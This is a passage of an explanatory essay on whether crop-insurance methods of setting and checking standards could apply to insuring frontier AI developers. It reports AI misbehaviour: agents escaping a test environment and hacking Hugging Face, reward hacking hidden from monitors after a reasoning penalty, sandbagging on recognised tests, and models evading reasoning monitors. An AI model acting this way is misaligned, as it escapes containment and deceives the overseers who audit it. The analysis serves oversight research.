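Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The agreement about protecting them applies only to developers that keep their weights private, since some companies publish theirs. It also does not specify how strong an attacker a developer should be able to resist, and keeping out ordinary criminals is much cheaper than keeping out a foreign intelligence service.

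Incident reporting also becomes contentious when deciding which incidents count. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's triggers require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. An insurer would still want to hear about such a break-in, just as a crop insurer wants to hear about hail damage before anyone has calculated the loss. The AI insurer would therefore need a lower reporting threshold in its contract.

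Developers can agree to test for dangerous capabilities without agreeing on how to do it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one developer might give it an exam, while another might compare how far novices get with and without its help. There would be no way to convert one score into the other. The exam score would also be a less reliable measure of the model's ability if the questions were in its training data, which is why Google DeepMind (2026) began a trial in which the developer never sees the outside testers' questions.

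A low score can also have several explanations. The model may lack the ability, the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. The last possibility, which the Argon report discusses under its own heading, doesn't arise when an agronomist takes a soil sample.

### A precaution that hid the problem

During training, AI models often learn to take shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that has to fix a faulty program might alter the program's tests so that they pass, and be rewarded without fixing anything. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and plans to take a shortcut sometimes appear there. Penalising such passages seems like a sensible precaution.

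*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

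If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to about 46, a fourfold increase. In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for a larger one.

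This penalty changed the evidence that a monitor would have used to judge whether it had worked, whereas weedkiller doesn't affect the scale that weighs the harvest. An insurer that required developers to penalise talk of cheating, and checked compliance by searching the reasoning for such talk, would have recorded a large improvement while the model cheated more. A better rule would require developers to leave the written reasoning alone and look for shortcuts in the finished work.

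Experts would probably have rejected the precaution if the insurer had asked them. OpenAI researchers had published a similar result in 2025, and Google cites its own case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident therefore exposes a different weakness, which is that a training run can depart from the developer's intended practice. Google intended to follow the recommended practice, so an insurer reading only its stated policy would have found nothing wrong.

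### Who could serve as a disinterested expert

RMA can keep its strict rule against experts with an interest in the farmer or the crop because public universities employ thousands of agronomists who don't work for farmers. Much of the expertise on frontier AI belongs to people who work for the developers, used to work for them or might soon.

The contributor notes to *Trust but Verify* show that independent experts can move to AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report while at other organisations, so the moves don't count against it. But an insurer relying on them as independent experts would now need to replace them.

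Outside evaluators also have ties to AI developers. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors who work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Apollo is also running a pilot with OpenAI for "embedded evaluations". Under the farm rule, a paid arrangement of that kind would disqualify Apollo from giving an opinion on OpenAI.

The people building AI insurance also overlap with the evaluators. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurers can develop and enforce safety standards. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, a leading evaluator, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. Such ties can bring knowledge as well as bias, since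 someone who has never worked with a frontier model may not know what to look for.

An agronomist who advises one grower can still judge another across the county. An AI insurer could similarly let an evaluator that works with OpenAI judge Google. This would work less well in AI, because there are so few developers that an established evaluator may have contracts with most of them. An employee of a rival developer would also have a reason to be harsh, or to be lenient about a practice their own employer uses.

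Government institutes and universities are the closest match to the agronomists. The trial that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 includes Singapore's AI safety institute and uses encryption to keep the test questions confidential. It covers a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of the company's smaller ones. If no neutral expert is available, an insurer could ask for a second opinion, as RMA does. Two evaluators with ties to different developers would be better than one, though they might still share the industry's assumptions.

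### Whether a usable minimum already exists

CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through safety frameworks that developers implement and publish. An insurer could build a minimum standard on that consensus by requiring a developer to publish and follow a framework, secure its private model weights, test for the four dangers before release, bring in outside testers and report incidents. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues that insurers can take minimum requirements for businesses that use AI from existing frameworks, including NIST's.

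The best argument for applying a good-practice rule to AI developers is that crop insurance doesn't need a complete theory of good farming either. The rule is useful largely because it excludes plainly poor work. A developer that released a model without testing it, or ignored its own framework, would be similarly easy to judge. Experts could agree that running no tests was bad practice even if they disagreed about which test was best.

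Insurers have also helped to create standards where none existed. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories when electricity brought new fire hazards, and that it researched the risks, wrote standards and certified products. On this view, an AI insurer could start with a short list of standards and add to it as claims came in. But nobody can study AI catastrophes by causing them repeatedly, as an electrical laboratory could with appliance fires.

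Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would know which safety practices to require. They find little consensus on how to make many AI systems safer "beyond some broad ideas about audits, transparency, testing, and red teaming" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They draw their evidence from cyber insurance, where insurers commonly require encryption, firewalls and a second step at login, but often lack good evidence about which of these works best. Cyber insurers' claims files don't always record which safeguards were in place, because the lawyers overseeing an investigation may not want that information to come out in a lawsuit.

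Another objection is that the developer writes most of the standard it has to meet, whereas a crop insurer would not judge a farmer's weed control by the farmer's own definition of adequate. SB 53 legally binds a company to its own commitments, so a company that promises little can comply easily. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, also argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance.

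The objections are weaker if an insurer uses a minimum standard only to refuse cover or reduce a payment. The existing standards are probably good enough for an insurer to identify a developer that skipped basic precautions or broke its own promises. But meeting them doesn't show that a developer was safe enough, and they would be a poor basis for a discount.

Developers can rewrite their safety frameworks, which would be a problem for an insurer that relied on them. SB 53 allows a large developer to make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore legally weaken a commitment partway through an insurance policy. The crop programme holds farmers to the acreage report they filed at the start of the season. An AI insurer could similarly write the current version of the framework into the contract and require the developer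 to get the insurer's consent before adopting a weaker one.

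## How crop insurers check what a farmer did

The second premise of the comparison with AI is that an outsider can check whether the insured party follows the standard. Crop insurers start with what farmers report about their land and harvests, then check it against records, the field, neighbouring farms, and statistics on thousands of other policies.

An AIP's duty to check comes from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Standard Reinsurance Agreement* (2026), the contract under which the government reinsures the company. In an "inspection" under this agreement, the AIP must verify that the farmer filed the reports on time, gave correct information, planted the crop and is following good farming practice. It must also verify that its own agent or adjuster followed the FCIC's procedures. Verification requires evidence from independent people or documents, so asking the farmer whether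 a report is true doesn't count.

An AIP must accept every eligible applicant in a state where it sells policies. A private insurer can turn away a customer it distrusts, but an AIP usually has to insure the farmer and check the claims carefully.

Adjusters follow the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's *Loss Adjustment Manual Standards Handbook* (2026) when they check what a farmer did. The Risk Management Agency's *General Standards Handbook* (2026) contains the general rules for administering policies from crop year 2027.

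### Records of yields, sales and supplies

When a farmer files a claim, the adjuster checks that the past yields used to set the guarantee look reasonable, that the insurer averaged them correctly, and that the right figures appear on the acreage report. The adjuster investigates further if something looks wrong. A full inspection under the reinsurance agreement also covers the records supporting the last three years of yields the farmer certified.

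An approved yield can use ten years of records, so an inspector who reads only the latest three can miss false reports from earlier years. Suppose a farm produced 150 bushels an acre every year, but the farmer reported 200 for three of the seven earlier years. The ten-year average would be 165 bushels instead of 150, and at 75% coverage the guarantee would rise from 112.5 to about 124 bushels an acre.

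The farmer must keep records of planting, supplies, harvest and sales for three years after the crop year. The records must also cover uninsured land, because a farmer could otherwise understate an insured field's harvest by recording some of its grain as coming from an uninsured field. If an approved insurance provider or the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation has evidence that a farmer knowingly misreported a yield, it can correct that yield even after the three years have passed.

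By signing the application, the farmer also lets investigators get records from banks, warehouses, cotton gins, cooperatives and accountants. These records are harder to falsify than a farmer's notebook, because the farmer would have to deceive the people who keep them or get their help. A farmer who refuses access to the farm or to these records gets no indemnity for that year.

Poor records can cost an honest farmer money. In an example from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation's manual, a farmer has 100 irrigated acres of wheat with a guarantee of 5,000 bushels and 30 unirrigated acres with a guarantee of 750. The farmer harvests 3,000 bushels in total, then plants insured soybeans on the 30 acres. Unless the farmer has a history of growing two crops a year, the AIP at first pays only 35% of a wheat loss on land where the farmer plants a second insured crop.

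If the farmer's records show that the 30 acres produced 800 bushels of wheat, those acres had no loss, and the AIP pays the full $9,213 for the wheat. If the farmer has no separate records for those acres, the adjuster divides the harvest in proportion to the guarantees and credits the 30 acres with only 391 bushels. Those acres then appear to have a loss, which is subject to the reduction, so the payment falls to $8,432.

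Records also help when two causes leave a field looking the same. The policy covers a farmer who irrigates less because drought has lowered the river, but not one who does so because electricity has become expensive. Both crops will be short of water, so the adjuster may learn more from electricity bills and river levels than from the plants.

For organic farms, the manual suggests requesting the dates when the farmer controlled weeds and receipts that name the products used against insects and disease. A receipt shows that the farmer bought a product, but not that the farmer used it on the right field at the right time. The organic certifier may have inspected the farm long before the adjuster's visit, so adjusters can't conclude from the certifier's report alone that the farmer broke the rules of good practice.

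### Inspecting the field

Weed control is easiest to judge while the weeds are growing. The Loss Adjustment Manual includes standards for growing-season inspections, and the Risk Management Agency's *Program Performance Assessment Standards Handbook* (2026) has a procedure for the agency's own growing-season observations. But farmers bought more than three million policies in 2026, so inspectors can't visit every farm each summer. On most farms, they probably inspect the fields closely only after a claim.

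The 72-hour deadline for reporting damage is important. Farmers can report by telephone, and the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation tells approved insurance providers (AIPs) to assign an adjuster as quickly as possible. In the manual's example of an acceptable late notice, a corn farmer finishes harvesting on 1 October and the AIP receives the notice on 3 November. That is 18 days after the final deadline for notice but within the 60 days allowed for filing the claim. But the AIP will usually reject a late claim if the farmer has already cleared the crop and its stubble from the field.

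Before letting a farmer replant, abandon or destroy a damaged crop, the adjuster estimates the most the crop could still produce, assuming normal weather and proper care until harvest. After frost or hail, the adjuster may have to wait until it is clear which plants will recover. If the farmer destroys the crop without consent, the insurer treats that land as having produced at least the full guarantee. The farmer may then get no payment but still owes the premium.

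An appraisal can also separate damage the federal policy covers from damage it doesn't. Some farmers exclude hail and fire from the federal policy and insure against them privately, so after a hailstorm the federal adjuster has to subtract the hail loss from the claim. In the manual's example, a farmer has 270 acres of wheat with 65% coverage. The private insurer found no damage on 80 acres, 48% on 55 acres, 66% on 75 acres and complete loss on 60 acres, for a weighted average of 50.3%.

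The federal adjuster subtracts the 35% of the crop that the federal policy doesn't insure, which leaves 15.3%. The adjuster then divides that by 65% to express it as a share of the guarantee, about 23.5%. If the guarantee were 40 bushels an acre, the adjuster would count about 9.4 bushels as harvested. An adjuster dealing with weeds must also arrive at a number of bushels, but usually no second insurer has already measured the damage.

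During a farm visit, the adjuster checks the planting dates, measures the land if necessary, works out when and why the damage happened, and checks how much grain the farmer has stored. The adjuster also looks at how the farmer cared for the crop, including fertiliser, weedkiller and irrigation. Adjusters can use satellite images and GPS for some of these checks.

Insurers can also skip the visit that confirms the harvest is complete, but only for grain and cotton crops, and only when drought, excess moisture or falling prices caused losses across the area. The farmer must certify in writing that the harvest is finished, and the adjuster must confirm it from images that clearly show the field. This saves time after a widespread drought, but a satellite image of a harvested field doesn't show how well the farmer controlled weeds earlier in the season.

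The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation also bars adjusters from accepting gifts or advising farmers on how to farm. Adjusters must refer farming questions to an agricultural expert. An adjuster who recommended a herbicide in May would be judging their own advice if the crop failed in August. Agents generally can't adjust losses in the area where they sell policies, since a generous settlement would please their customers.

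### Comparing the field with its neighbours

The manual recommends photographing neighbouring fields of the same crop, type and variety on the same kind of soil. A drought should damage every unirrigated field in the neighbourhood, while one farmer's poor weed control will mostly damage that farmer's crop. If a field yields 60 bushels an acre while similar fields around it yield 110, drought alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

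A comparison with a neighbour's crop can give the adjuster a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove poor practice. A narrow band of hail can ruin one field and miss the next. Or the neighbour may have planted two weeks earlier, so the crop was past its most vulnerable stage when the heat arrived.

Photographs used to support a claim need embedded GPS coordinates or, if the camera can't record them, a recognisable object such as a building or a group of trees. The adjuster logs who took each picture, where and when, and photographs the whole field before taking close-ups. These rules make it harder for a farmer to pass off one bad corner as the whole field or to use pictures of someone else's field.

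A landlord and a tenant who each own a share of a crop may insure it with different companies. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation encourages the companies' adjusters to inspect the crop together, which gives the landlord's insurer a second opinion on a field it would have had to inspect anyway. If only one adjuster can attend, that adjuster shares the worksheets with the other company, which can disagree with the findings. If the companies can't agree on whether the tenant followed good farming practice, they refer the question to RMA's regional office.

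### Large claims and unusual patterns

AIPs also review some policies for quality control. The table shows what triggers a review, according to the Risk Management Agency's *Guidance for Updating the SRA Appendix IV Review Matrix*, which includes the 2024 requirements.

| Trigger | Policies the AIP must review |
|---|---|
| An indemnity above $200,000 | All |
| A claim on a policy that RMA has listed for a possible conflict of interest | All |
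| The same adjuster signed the farmer's claims three years in a row | At least 15% |
| Data mining finds a policy's results unusual for its peer group | Those that RMA selects |
| RMA assigns a particular policy for review | The assigned policy |
| The policy pays on a rainfall index | A random 3% |

Tolle (2026) told AIPs in *Revised RY2026 SRA Appendix IV Review Matrix* that the $200,000 reviews still applied in the reinsurance year that ended in June 2026. The Iowa corn farmer in the earlier example would have received $135 an acre for drought alone, and at that rate a farm would need about 1,480 acres to reach the threshold. When a farmer combines two plans of insurance, the threshold applies separately to each policy, so a farmer who collected $150,000 under each plan would receive $300,000 without triggering this review.

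Data mining means searching the programme's records for results that look unusual compared with those of similar farmers. The Agricultural Risk Protection Act of 2000 introduced it as part of a wider effort against fraud. The act also required RMA to work with the Farm Service Agency, the part of USDA that runs most other farm programmes and has offices across farming counties. The two agencies share referrals, compare their data and inspect farms.

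RMA sends the Farm Service Agency a list of farmers whose claims stand out, and local staff visit their fields during the growing season to do spot checks. Being on the list is not a finding of fraud, since a farmer may have had bad luck. An inspector who sees a healthy crop in July has useful evidence if the farmer reports in September that it never grew.

The 2000 Act also provides for statistical checks on the people who sell and adjust policies. An agent is flagged when their customers' claims reach 150% of the average for other agents in the area, unless the FCIC sets a different percentage. Adjusters can attract attention for accepting or denying unusually many claims.

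Conflict-of-interest reviews target policies with both a possible conflict and a high data-mining score. RMA uses records of agents, adjusters and company employees to find the possible conflicts, then scores each of those policies. According to *Appendix IV Review Types*, training slides from the insurer NAU Country, policies that score more than five points above the county average are listed for review. Insurers review a listed policy only if the farmer makes a claim.

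RMA has credited spot checks with large savings, on the grounds that flagged farmers claimed less afterwards. That comparison can exaggerate the effect. Suppose flagged farmers claimed an average of $60,000 in the year that got them flagged and $35,000 the next year. Many of them were flagged because they had an exceptionally bad year, and most would have done better the next year without any inspection. If average claims by similar farmers who weren't inspected fell from $60,000 to $40,000, the spot checks saved about $5,000 a farmer, not $25,000.

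A better list of suspicious farms helps little if the county office has no one free to visit them during the few weeks when the crop is in the field. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2005 that the Farm Service Agency was not carrying out all the inspections RMA had requested.

RMA has to draw a statistically valid sample of policies each year to estimate how often the programme pays the wrong amount, and by law it must report an improper-payment rate. Data mining can't provide that estimate because it deliberately picks unusual policies. Tolle reports in *Risk Management Agency Improper Payment Reviews* that RMA has begun the reviews for the 2027 reporting period. The rate isn't a measure of fraud, because it can include honest mistakes, such as a wrong acreage figure, and can miss fraudulent claims backed by convincing false records.

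### Three frauds

Robert and Viki Warren grew tomatoes in western North Carolina and made false claims for lost crops. Workers once scattered ice cubes in a tomato field, beat the plants and photographed the result as hail damage. In 2005 a federal court sentenced Robert Warren to more than six years in prison. GPS coordinates wouldn't have exposed the fraud, because the damage in the photographs was real and only its cause was faked. Weather records or the neighbours' undamaged plants could have, because a hailstorm severe enough to ruin one field usually damages nearby fields too.

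The Kentucky tobacco cases were harder to catch by inspecting farms, because some of the people responsible for the checks were involved. Farmers claimed losses on tobacco they had grown and sold, and federal prosecutors convicted insurance agents and adjusters as well as farmers. A corrupt adjuster can supply a false appraisal and the paperwork to support it. The quality-control rules address this by requiring some reviews when one adjuster keeps signing the same farmer's claims. Sales records from an honest warehouse also help, because the adjuster doesn't control them.

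Two ranchers in southeastern Colorado who had rainfall insurance pleaded guilty to taking part in a scheme to tamper with government rain gauges in 2016 and 2017. People covered or blocked the gauges to make them record less rain than fell. The ranchers agreed to pay about $6.6 million to resolve the criminal and civil cases.

When payments depend on a rain gauge, policyholders have a reason to tamper with it, and statistical checks are less useful for catching them. The Risk Management Agency doesn't generally use data mining on index policies, because farmers in similar locations all show the same losses and nobody stands out. A blocked gauge could also raise payments to honest ranchers nearby, so comparing policyholders with each other wouldn't reveal the tampering. Comparing the gauge's readings with those of other gauges or with weather radar would be more likely to reveal it.

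Even with rainfall insurance, the AIP must check the farming practice the farmer reports. The Risk Management Agency added this requirement after concerns that some farmers were reporting the wrong practice and getting higher guarantees than they should have.

### What makes a field checkable

Because a field stays in place, an adjuster can return to it, compare it with last month's satellite image and ask another expert to look. The crop doesn't last as long, so insurers require farmers to leave sample strips, give prompt notice and get consent before destroying anything. A crop is easier to hide once it leaves the field, as the tobacco cases showed, and the insurer then depends much more on records.

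An insurer can also use the yields of neighbours who grew the same crop in the same weather to estimate what the farmer should have harvested that year. An average of past yields can't provide that estimate. The estimate is less reliable for an unusual crop or an isolated farm, because the nearest comparable field may have had different weather.

Corn grows the same way whether or not anyone inspects it. A farmer who expects a visit can tidy the edge of a field or spray the weeds the day before, but can't restore the growth the crop lost to those weeds in June. An adjuster who arrives in August can therefore learn something about the farmer's work earlier in the season, even if the farmer knew the exact date of the visit.

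## What an outside auditor can check at an AI developer

The second premise holds in AI only if an outsider can check a developer's work about as well as an adjuster can check a field. The nearest working equivalent is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund or editing a file). A company whose agent passes an audit can get insurance for that agent. But AIUC-1 covers products built on AI models, not how a frontier developer trains the models.

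### How AIUC-1 links an audit to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes the standard. The standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales listing for a certification support service. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

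The audit firm Schellman describes how a company gets certified. AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and software. It then runs simulated attacks on the company's AI agent to look for problems such as invented answers, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor compares the company's evidence with the standard. Schellman was the first firm authorised to do these audits. BSI also offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls under the same scheme, through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The audit is annual, and the technical tests are at least quarterly.

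AIUC's insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, according to *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman. AgentCertified, a website on agent certification, says AIUC requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks and an independent audit before it issues cover, and that the price depends on the audit's results. If that is right, AIUC uses the audit both as a condition of cover and to set the premium, while the crop programme mostly does only the first.

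AIUC also helps a customer fix its agent and then tests the result, two jobs that the crop programme keeps separate. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't give advice, which reduces the conflict of interest in the audit but not in the simulated attacks. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality site, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative from a single small company.

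Suppose a retailer insures a customer-service agent that runs on a frontier developer's model. The testers can find out whether the agent will give one customer's address to another, but they would learn little about how the developer trained the model, who can copy its weights, or what the developer's unreleased models can do.

### A proposal for auditing the developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the whole company. Outside experts with access to confidential information would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could carry out such audits.

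The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would look at the developer's models, software and computing hardware, and at how the developer makes decisions. The hardware matters because a developer that can't account for its computing power may have trained a model the auditor doesn't know about.

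Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole because an accurate finding about one product can still mislead. A developer's best-known chatbot may have strong safeguards while its staff use a more capable model with fewer. The developer may relax a filter after the auditor has tested it. Or it may protect its public service well but leave the model weights exposed on an internal server. Federal crop insurance deals with a similar problem by requiring farmers to keep records for their uninsured fields too.

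The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What auditors can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the company hides |
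| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of good results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
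| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspections; several audit teams; visits at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if auditors and developers invested in standard methods and better ways to protect confidential information. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

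Existing practice fell well short of that. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access to a model that an ordinary customer has. They tested it once, and developers rarely gave them access to reassess the risks after an update. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model works against its own developer) was among the first AAL-1 audits, according to Brundage and colleagues.

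Audits at the two lower levels are better at catching mistakes than lies, because auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Crop insurers can't make that assumption, and an AAL-2 auditor who does could miss deception by an AI developer comparable to the faked hail damage in North Carolina.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside evaluators gained more access during 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR test internal models and read confidential evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's repost of METR's summary, the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control over the report.

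METR also lists two exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that monitor a developer's own AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems, and another METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic had also signed an accord with the White House in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє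 незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

The most revealing case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI doing part of the research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic.

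Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers who could explain the figures, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This is like auditing a farm by reading its books and talking to its workers without inspecting the fields.

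METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate. But readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

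Redactions had been a smaller issue in March, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. That review dealt with five redactions, and METR thought that disclosing the redacted passages would have hurt Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

METR's access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

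METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An insurer relying on the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic itself that the models were still below that threshold.

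An auditor can also find that a developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, even if every figure is correct. METR (2026) made that criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

### Comparing the checks with those on a farm

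Most of the records an AI auditor needs, such as training logs and test results, come from the developer itself, whereas a crop insurer can get sales records from a warehouse. If a developer rents computing power, the cloud company also has records, which an auditor could use in the same way. But Google owns data centres, so an auditor would have to rely on Google's own accounts of what it ran there.

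An auditor can partly check a developer's reported results by rerunning a sample of its tests. Suppose a developer reports twelve safety tests and the auditor reruns three at random. If the developer misreported four of the twelve, the auditor would have about a 75% chance of picking at least one of them. If it misreported only one, the chance would be 25%. Sampling is likely to catch widespread misreporting but can easily miss a single false result, even an important one.

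The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI show that outsiders can find real weaknesses in a few weeks if the developer lets them try. An AI auditor can also repeat an attack thousands of times, whereas a crop insurance adjuster can't regrow a field to inspect it again. But the auditor needs to know that the model being tested is the same one customers or staff use, with the same filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to verify this at AAL-2.

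A gap between two frontier developers is harder to interpret than a gap between neighbouring farms, because there are few developers and they train different models on different data. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, compared with 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. An auditor couldn't tell from the comparison alone which explanation was right.

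An AI insurer would have too few frontier developers for the kind of data mining that the crop programme uses. Since a large developer's AI agents perform a great many actions in ordinary use, the insurer could sample those instead. The sample would give a good estimate of how often common faults occur, such as agents deleting files without permission, but it would be little help in estimating the risk of a disaster that might happen once in a billion actions.

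### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a field of corn, an AI model may detect that it is being tested, from signs such as an artificial task or an implausible setting, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. This is the most important difference between auditing a developer and inspecting a farm, because an auditor who sees good behaviour in a test may learn nothing about how the model would behave elsewhere.

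A model that took a harmful action once in every 1,000 runs would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test runs without taking one (0.999^3,000). So 3,000 clean runs would be good evidence that the true rate was lower, provided the model behaved in tests as it did in use. If the model recognised the tests and behaved better in them, another 30,000 runs of the same kind wouldn't show how often it took harmful actions in use.

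Auditors can try to get around this by reading a model's written reasoning, which may mention that the model suspects a test or plans to break a rule. That evidence is becoming less dependable. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems have weakened (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some have weakened faster than the researchers expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

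Models can now solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. An auditor who reads GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning could therefore miss substantial reasoning that the model never wrote out.

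AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although this is still difficult when the reasoning is tens of thousands of words long. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave content out without being told to in ordinary use. It also found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

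AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't yet understand well. An insurer could require a developer to monitor its AI agents, since an imperfect monitor catches some problems, but the insurer should not treat a lack of alarms as proof that nothing went wrong.

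### What an audit can establish now

An auditor can check whether a developer took a precaution much more easily than whether the precaution worked.

| The developer's claim | How an auditor could check it | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| "Only authorised staff can copy our private model weights" | Read the access records and try to break in | Largely, though a skilled state attacker might succeed where the auditor failed |
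| "We ran the tests we promised before release" | Compare dated logs with the release decision; rerun a sample | Yes |
| "We followed our own release rules" | Read the decision records and interview the staff involved | Yes, for the releases the auditor examines |
| "We reported every serious incident" | Compare internal logs with the reports; interview staff | Partly, because nobody logs an incident that nobody noticed |
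| "We have no secret training runs" | Account for all the developer's computing power | Not reliably |
| "Our model is safe" | No existing test or combination of tests is enough | No |

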